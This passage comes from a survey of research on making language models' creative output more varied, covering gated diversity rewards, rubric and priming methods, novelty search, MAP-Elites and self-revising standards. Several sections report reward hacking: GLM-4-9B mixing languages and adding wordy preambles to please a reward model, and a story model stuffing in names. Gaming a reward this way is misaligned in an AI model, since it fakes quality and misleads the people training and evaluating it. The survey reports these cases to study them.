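The losses on proposed papers may not matter, because that score measures similarity to a paper that scientists actually wrote, and varied proposals can't all resemble it. The second row is more worrying. With reasoning on, the average distance between answers to the same open-ended request rose to 0.909, nearly the distance between unrelated texts. On the creative requests, where variety also rose sharply, quality fell by almost a third.

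GLM-4-9B exploited the reward in two ways. It mixed languages so often that the researchers raised the language penalty at least a hundredfold. It also began answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...", because the reward model tends to favour wordy text. Deleting the preambles raised its score on the creative requests to about 3.3, still well below its starting score.

In the published examples, the original Qwen3-8B was asked six times for a well-received book and always named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The trained model named six different books, but four had similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

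### A gate for short stories

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, define variety by features a reader could recognise. A language-model judge, Gemma 3 12B, assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral) and one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy). It also lists the story's named entities, such as characters and places. The diversity score is highest when ten stories for the same prompt spread evenly over the categories and share few names.

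For quality, the judge and some simple rules check whether the story follows the prompt, is complete and contains no commentary outside the story. The quality score is the share of checks passed, or −1 if the text is malformed. Leaving aside a penalty for short stories, the reward is

quality, if quality is below 2/3

quality + diversity, if quality is 2/3 or more

A story that passes one check earns 0.33 however unusual it is, which is more than the 0 it would earn for passing none. This difference matters early in training, because a model that wrote only stories below the threshold would have nothing to learn from if they all earned the same reward.

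The researchers tested thresholds of 2/3 and 1 on separate prompts and chose 2/3. This lower threshold lets a story fail one check, so an unfinished story with a diversity score of 0.9 gets a higher reward (1.57) than a finished one with a diversity score of 0.5 (1.5). In practice this did little harm, since 98.5% of the stories from the trained Llama-3.1-8B were complete, compared with 72.6% before training.

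Even a well-chosen quality threshold can prevent a model from learning variety. Before using the reward, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained a version of their model without instruction tuning on passages from 150 books to broaden its writing. They then added back part of the changes that instruction tuning had made. With 40% or less of those changes, the model could not stay above the threshold long enough to learn variety. With all of them, it was too constrained to become more varied, so they settled on 60%.

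After training, ten stories by Llama covered an average of 3.4 genres instead of 1.9. The share that followed the prompt fell slightly, from 99.7% to 98.1%. The first version of the diversity score led the model to fill stories with names, raising the number of different names in a group from 28 to 62, so the researchers limited how much extra names could raise the score.

The same Gemma model judged the stories during training and testing. Its labels matched human labels about 90% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other, but a model trained on its judgments can still learn to exploit its errors. Embedding distance, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.125 to 0.226, compared with 0.297 for human stories.

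Three people also rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts. On a five-point scale, the gated method averaged 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for diversity. One rival method had similar quality but scored 2.82 for diversity. Another had the highest embedding distance of any model tested, but people gave it 2.95 for diversity and 1.79 for quality. This is good evidence that the gated method beats those rivals. The ratings don't measure how much training improved the original model, because the raters did not see its stories.

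### Changing the examples instead of the bonus

Two other methods increased variety without rewarding it directly. One of them, *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), starts from rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer. Normally a grader checks each criterion but training uses only the total score, which hides what the model keeps getting wrong. *RISE-RL* gives each criterion a priority by multiplying its weight by the number of answers that miss it. If six of eight stories lack a proper ending and that criterion has a weight of 5, its priority is 30. A criterion with a weight of 8 that two stories miss has a priority of 16.

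The method adds the five highest-priority criteria to the prompt and has the model write eight more answers. It keeps only those that score above the unguided answers' average on the full rubric, since improving one part of an answer, such as the ending, may make another part worse. The model then learns to write such answers from the original prompt, with extra weight on words it would otherwise be unlikely to choose. Once adding the criteria stops helping much, ordinary training continues without them.

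On a creative-writing benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 64.9 both before and after ordinary rubric training, and 71.0 with this method. The 4-billion-parameter version also improved, and its creative writing became 5.8% more varied than the original model's. The hints slowed training, but the smaller model still scored lower on writing when it was given ordinary rubric training for about the same number of hours.

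Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, used a base model to restore variety to its instruction-tuned version. A base model, which has not yet had instruction tuning, writes more varied but less reliable text. They had the two models write answers together, with the base model supplying words where many continuations were plausible and the tuned model supplying the punctuation and more predictable words. They put markers around the base model's contributions and trained the tuned model on 12,000 such answers, which taught it to insert the markers itself and write more freely between them.

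For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised embedding distance by 48%, from 0.309 to 0.458. GPT-5 mini's rating of the stories' relevance fell from 3.99 to 3.39 out of 5, although a model trained on experts' edits rated the writing higher. Human readers compared sets of five stories for 50 prompts. They found the new model's sets more creative 70.3% of the time but more diverse only 57.4% of the time, and the diversity result was not statistically significant. The readers agreed so poorly about quality that the researchers dropped that comparison.

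### The creative paradox

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, argue that rewarding creative answers is self-defeating because training makes a successful answer more likely to recur, and an answer that recurs is no longer new. They call this the creative paradox. Their November paper proposes training the process that leads to an answer rather than the answer itself.

The method uses two models. A priming model reads the request and writes a short piece of advice, called a primer. A second model reads the request and the primer and writes the answer. Training updates only the priming model. In one example, the request was to describe the first thing a time traveller notices. The primer advised focusing on one object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the answer described an obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

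During training, the priming model writes eight primers per request, and the second model writes eight answers to each. An answer's creativity is its distance from the original model's usual answers, multiplied by a soft quality gate:

creativity = distance × 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*q* + 5)))

Here *q* is the reward model's score. An answer with a score of −3 keeps 88% of its distance, one with −5 keeps half and one with −7 keeps 12%, so a tiny change in score only slightly changes how much distance an answer keeps. The primer's reward is the average creativity of its answers, multiplied by scores for how varied those answers are, how much they differ from other primers' answers, and how good, varied and specific to the request the primers are.

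In the main test, each method wrote 64 answers to each of 100 requests. The primed model averaged 22.8 answers per request that were good, different from the original model's answers, and distinct from each other. Two methods that trained the answering model directly averaged 16.4 and 7.6. Average quality fell from 90.5 to 85.7 out of 100. With the primers, four commercial models not used in training also gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, with slightly higher quality.

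Albalak and colleagues' evidence for the paradox is an experiment that gave one of the direct methods up to eight times as many training answers per request. Its answers moved further from the original model's, but their quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1 and the number of distinct answers fell from 33.4 to 24.5. Ordinary reward hacking would produce much the same pattern. The paradox also applies to primers, because training makes successful ones more likely to recur, so the reward needs separate terms that favor varied primers. Priming clearly worked better in these tests, but the methods differed in both their rewards and what they trained, so separating process from product may not explain the whole advantage.

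### Whether readers would notice

A gain is more convincing when the test differs from the reward. The five methods vary a good deal in this respect.

| Method | Quality in training | Quality in testing | Diversity in training | Diversity in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDA | Skywork reward model | Another Skywork model, two GPT-4o models, standard tests | Embedding distance | Embedding distance, a trained classifier |
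| Short stories | Gemma 3 and simple rules | The same, plus three people | Gemma 3's labels | The same, embedding distance, three people |
| RISE-RL | Rubrics graded by gpt-oss-120b | Separate benchmarks | No direct reward | A prompted evaluation of six answers at a time |
| CreativeInstruct | No reward | GPT-5 mini, a writing reward model | No reward | Embeddings, GPT-5 mini, three people |
| Creative Priming | Skywork reward model | A larger Qwen model | Embedding distance | A different embedding model, a similarity classifier |

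*Forty Shades of Blue* reports no human ratings, and its largest gains are on a measure very close to its diversity reward. Creative Priming deliberately switches embedding models, which is a better precaution, but two models can still miss the same differences. In the CreativeInstruct experiment, embedding distance rose 48%, but readers showed only a slight and uncertain preference. The short-story raters saw clearer differences in variety, perhaps because genre and tone are easier to notice than embedding distance.

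### What the gate leaves open

A gate still needs a threshold, and an automatic rule can set a bad one. In the brick example, suppose the worst of the untrained model's five answers had scored −2 instead of 2. The threshold would drop from 3 to −0.6, and the nonsense answer would pass and earn about 40 points, twice as much as the candle stand. The right threshold also depends on the use. A brainstorming tool can use a low one because its user will discard bad ideas, but a program that publishes stories automatically needs a higher one.

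Someone must also choose the model that measures quality, and that model's errors affect which answers pass the gate. GLM's preambles could pass because the Skywork model gives higher scores to wordy answers, and raising the threshold would not correct that bias.

How the reward measures difference matters just as much. When Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced their diversity score with embedding distance, the trained model reached a distance of 0.230, almost the same as the 0.226 under their original reward. But ten of its stories covered only 54% of the three styles on average, no more than before training, compared with 80% under the original reward. Embedding distance did not capture this difference in style between the two models.

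## Searching without a stated goal

Even with a gated reward, a developer has to decide in advance what counts as good and what counts as different. Some researchers in artificial evolution have argued for stating no goal at all, because a goal can point a search in the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You escape by first pushing your fingers together, but a program that scored each move by the distance between the fingers would never do that.

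### Novelty search

Their alternative, novelty search, keeps the usual cycle of variation and selection but replaces the fitness function with a measure of how new a candidate's behaviour is. The developer first chooses a behaviour description, which turns what a candidate does into numbers. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the position where it stops. The novelty of a candidate *x* is then its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

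ρ(*x*) = [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)] / *k*

The neighbours come from the current generation and from an archive of earlier behaviours that were very novel when they first appeared. The archive keeps the search from being rewarded for returning to old behaviours.

In the maze, the distance is the square of the gap between two stopping points. If *k* is 2, a robot that stops 1 and 3 units from its two nearest neighbours scores (1 + 9)/2, or 5. One that stops 10 and 14 units away scores 148, so the program is more likely to breed from it, even if it stopped further from the exit.

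Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a robot through two mazes with dead ends close to the exit. They compared novelty search with two versions of the same algorithm, one that selected robots for finishing near the exit and one that selected them at random.

| Selection by | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
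| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the easier maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as the goal-directed version. On the harder one, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than chance, because it kept favoring robots stuck in dead ends.

The search still depended partly on the goal, though, because the researchers described behaviour by position in a task that consisted of reaching a position. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs, since robots in quite different places now counted as the same. A more detailed description, with 200 points along the robot's path, worked about as well as the stopping point alone. A developer can therefore include unnecessary detail, but still needs some idea of which differences matter to avoid leaving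 them out. The program also had to check whether each robot had reached the exit, and a story generator has no such check.

### Picbreeder's images as targets

*Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes a website for breeding pictures, intended for cases where fitness is subjective or hard to express formally. Visitors chose which images to breed from, as in Karl Sims's program, but they could also publish an image for others to continue breeding. The site had no overall goal, yet its users bred recognisable images of skulls, butterflies and cars.

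Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same software could find six of these images again when given each as a target. Fitness was now pixel-by-pixel similarity to the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
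|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept these images because they liked them, but a program searching for a skull would have discarded them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would make this problem worse, because the ancestors don't look like a skull.

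The comparison is somewhat unfair to goal-directed search. Picbreeder's visitors never had to produce that particular skull. They published nearly 10,000 images, and the researchers chose targets from among the successes. Woolley and Stanley themselves say that a person who tried to breed the skull again from scratch would almost certainly fail. The failures also depend on the search method. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that reproduced such images well by fixing a network's structure and gradually adjusting all its weights to reduce the error. The experiment does support the claim that searching without a target can be a good way to find something interesting but a poor way to find one particular thing. That may be enough for someone who wants good stories rather than a specific story.

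### New but worthless

One objection to searching for novelty alone is that a large space contains an endless supply of new but worthless things. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls from the harder maze, so that a robot could wander into empty space and always stop somewhere new. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in 2. The walls had acted as a hidden quality standard, because inside them a robot could keep reaching new places only by learning to steer. Text generation has no comparable limit, since a program can always produce another random string.

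Random noise causes a related problem for curious agents, which are programs rewarded for encountering things they cannot predict. Researchers often illustrate it with a television that shows only static. The next picture is always unpredictable, so an agent can collect rewards forever by watching it. A common remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning the drop in prediction error. Suppose an agent's average error on the static is 10 on both Monday and Tuesday, while its error on an unfamiliar tune falls from 8 to 5. If the reward is based on error, the static earns more than the tune on both days. If it is based on progress, the static earns 0 and the tune earns 3.

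*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in programs that choose their own training tasks. Some of these programs pick tasks on which an agent's average result falls far short of the best known result, which may be tasks that depend mostly on luck. Choosing tasks by learning progress helps with this, but it does not exclude trivial tasks, so an agent could keep learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways indefinitely.

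### Minimal criteria

In 2010 Lehman and Stanley proposed adding a minimal criterion to novelty search, a condition that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. They based the idea on natural evolution, in which organisms must survive and reproduce but don't have to do so in any particular way. In two maze experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or goal-directed search.

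A minimal criterion works like the quality gates used in training language models, and can be too strict or too lenient. For the maze without walls, a developer could require the robot to stop inside the original boundary. A criterion for stories is much harder to find. Requiring correct grammar would let in many pointless stories, while requiring a story to be moving would mean measuring a quality that nobody can specify.

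### MAP-Elites and the choice of axes

Quality-diversity methods look for the best candidate of each type instead of the best overall. The best-known, MAP-Elites, divides the possibilities into a grid and keeps one candidate per cell. It picks a stored candidate at random, makes a changed copy, measures the copy's quality and finds the cell it belongs to. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy is better than the candidate already there.

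Suppose the grid sorts uses for a brick by whether they are indoors or outdoors and whether they leave the brick whole. The usual measure of success, the QD score, is the sum of the quality scores in the filled cells.

| New use | Cell | Quality | Result | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden wall | outdoors, whole | 9 | fills an empty cell | 9 |
| Doorstop | indoors, whole | 6 | fills an empty cell | 15 |
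| Candle stand | indoors, whole | 8 | replaces the doorstop | 17 |
| Crushed brick for drainage | outdoors, broken | 5 | fills an empty cell | 22 |
| Edging for a flower bed | outdoors, whole | 8 | loses to the wall | 22 |

The crushed brick stays although the edging scores higher, because the two are never compared. This protects unusual ideas while they are still weak, and some of them may lead to better ones. But which ideas stay depends on the axes. If the second axis had been practical or decorative, the wall and the edging would both have stayed, and the crushed brick would have lost to the wall. Any idea can also fill an empty cell, so a suggestion to grind a brick into soup could occupy the indoor, broken cell until a higher-scoring idea replaced it.

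### People as the selectors

Picbreeder had a person make every selection. Nobody had to define value, but users chose according to their own view of it, so the archive reflects their tastes. Earle and colleagues mention one prolific user who kept breeding clean shapes and straight lines. Woolley and Stanley later had a person choose interesting behaviours on screen while novelty search helped to supply them.

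People get tired of judging images, however. Picbreeder spread the work over many visitors and still took about eight years to collect its images, which a language model could judge in less than a day. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the visitors with models.

### Language models as judges of interest

Zhang's group dealt with the silverware problem by asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting. Their main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. It included 15 tasks that the researchers counted as interesting, 90 boring variations such as collecting more of the same item, and 1,023 tasks the agent could never complete. The program favoured tasks with high learning progress but multiplied a task's weight by 0.001 if GPT-3 labelled it boring. If all 105 achievable tasks offered equal progress, correct labels would cut the share of practice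 spent on boring ones from 86% to 0.6%.

The agent learned 82 tasks with these labels, 55 with learning progress alone and 4 when it practised tasks at random. Of the interesting tasks, it learned 14, 9 and 3 respectively. This is good evidence that ignoring near-repetitions helps an agent learn, and that a language model can recognise them. It is much weaker evidence that the model can tell an important new idea from a pointless one, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting and made the boring ones obviously boring.

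*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list. A language model proposes a task and writes code for both the simulated world and the reward. A check then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. The program trains an agent on the remaining tasks and records both successes and failures, which help the model judge what to propose next. The researchers describe "interesting" as novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. The standard definition of creativity relies on the same vague terms, but here the model's training data determines what they mean.

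*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai et al., 2023) applied language models to MAP-Elites. Its poetry grid had five forms, from haiku to hymn, and five tones, from happy to reflective. GPT-4 rewrote a stored poem in a different form and tone, assigned the result to a cell and rated it from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD score was 250. After 200 rounds the search scored 130, compared with 76 for requesting 200 poems without guidance and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one starting poem.

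However, simply asking GPT-4 for a good poem in a randomly chosen form and tone did about as well as an improved version of the search. The difficult part is naming the 25 cells, since a capable model can mostly fill them on request once they are named. When the researchers instead sorted stories by whether the hero was a spy or a politician, many neglected the relationship between the two characters, which a writer would naturally care about.

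Human ratings of opinion pieces and short stories also showed little advantage for the search, which got 0.772 on a combined measure of quality and variety, against 0.767 for texts sampled from one fixed prompt. The researchers and some colleagues rated the texts without knowing which method had produced each one. Their ratings mostly agreed with the model's, but less so for texts the model scored as almost perfect, which Bradley and colleagues suspect is due to reward hacking.

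A newer method, in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026), raised the quality-diversity (QD) score on creative writing from 44.8 to 63.3 and the share of grid cells filled from 37% to 52%. These results are a clear improvement in filling the grid, but they don't show whether the grid has the right axes.

Earle and colleagues came closest to searching without a goal. They rebuilt Picbreeder and had Gemini 2.5 Pro make the choices that human visitors made on the original site, with hardly any guidance about what to look for. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations. They measured coverage, or how widely an archive spreads out, using embeddings of the images and of model-written captions.

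| Who chose the images | Coverage by appearance | Coverage by caption |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with random choices a quarter of the time | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 different personality prompts | 0.665 | 0.734 |

Images chosen by Gemini alone were hardly more spread out than randomly chosen ones, although they were more recognisable. Its archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox-like or fishbone-like shapes. In one run shown on the project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), every image on the top-rated list showed the lid of a soda can and had the maximum rating of 5.

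With 1,000 personality prompts, coverage measured by captions slightly exceeded that of the human archive. But 10 to 20% of these archives consisted of fine-grained, mostly grey patterns that people could not interpret. The captioning model may have described similar patterns in many ways, which would make noise look like a variety of subjects. Two smaller models filled their archives with such patterns even without the personality prompts. Replacing the visitors with a language model therefore brought back the random-noise problem, because the model selected these patterns.

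Models' ratings of how interesting problems are suggest another way a search could drift. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, had 63 people and 12 language models rate competition maths problems. Some models matched people's average ratings about as closely as one half of the people matched the other half. But difficulty accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the reasoning models' interest ratings, compared with 47% for a typical person. Noise probably lowers the human figure, because each person rated a problem only once. Even so, a program guided by one of these models might keep choosing harder problems, whether or not people would find them more interesting.

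The question also has to separate good candidates from bad ones. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), GPT-4o and people generally agreed on whether an image was interesting, but both said yes to nearly every image. A search that selected images with this question would reject almost nothing.

### Systems that change their own standards

In all these methods, someone chooses the standard, or the judge that applies it, before the search begins. Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, argues that sceptics will see a program as an extension of its programmer unless it can change its own standards. Jennings calls this creative autonomy, which requires a program to evaluate work without asking anyone at the time, to change its standards without being told when or how, and to do neither purely at random.

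In Jennings's design, the program first learns the preferences of several critics and gives more weight to some than to others. With only one critic, it could do little more than repeat that critic's taste. It also stores its past successes and must not let their average value fall too far, a rule that Jennings compares to pride. Suppose a favourite critic praised one of its poems and later attacks a very similar one. The program has to update its record of the critic's preferences, which lowers the value of the earlier poem. To keep the average up, it adds a standard of its own by which the earlier poem is still good. Jennings had not built the system, so whether it would develop interesting standards or merely stubborn ones remains untested.

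In 2015, Kazjon Grace and Mary Lou Maher proposed another way for a program to set its own goals. They used Berlyne's idea of specific curiosity, the desire to resolve a particular puzzle rather than a general appetite for novelty. In their framework, a surprising artefact gives the program a new goal. For instance, a recipe program that came across a successful dish of strawberries and anchovies might look for other pairings of fruit and salted fish until such dishes were no longer surprising. The developer doesn't have to foresee this goal, but what counts as surprising depends on which recipes the program has learned from, and diners may not care about what it finds.

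Some standards do not refer to an audience. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) defines interestingness as how much further a program can expect to compress what it observes, an idea close to Schmidhuber's theory. Static rightly fails this test because it has no regularities to compress. But a program that kept finding regularities in old bus timetables could satisfy the definition for years, even if its findings were of no use to anyone.

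Jennings suggests that a program's standards could stay close to human ones if it tried to keep its opinions within a certain distance of those of the critics it favours. This works only if some of those critics are people. Jennings also allows for a society made up entirely of programs, whose members could all drift away from human standards while staying close to one another.

Another option is to learn the standard from what people have already singled out. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) did this with Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main results of each file. A simple model used features of each theorem's statement, its proof and the earlier results it builds on. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same subfield, it ranked the listed one higher 78% of the time. A language-model judge that saw only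 the statement was right 76% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 81%.

Gangloff also compared these lists with two other signs of interest, whether a theorem appears on a curated list and whether it has a name. One set of weights predicted all three almost as well as separate weights did. For the main results, the shared weights were right 75.8% of the time and the separate ones 78.3%. Since guessing gives 50%, the shared weights kept 91% (25.8/28.3) of the separate weights' improvement over guessing. For the other two signs, they kept 98 to 99%. Mathematicians' standards may therefore have enough in common for a program to learn them, at least for established kinds of theorem.

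A learned standard would still be a proxy. Gangloff's shared weights give higher scores to proofs that are long relative to the statement, so a program rewarded by them could pad its proofs. Past choices are also weak evidence about work unlike anything people have judged before, which a program that revises its own standards might produce. Its developers would have to keep asking people to judge its newest work, especially the pieces that its own standard rates much higher than the learned one does.
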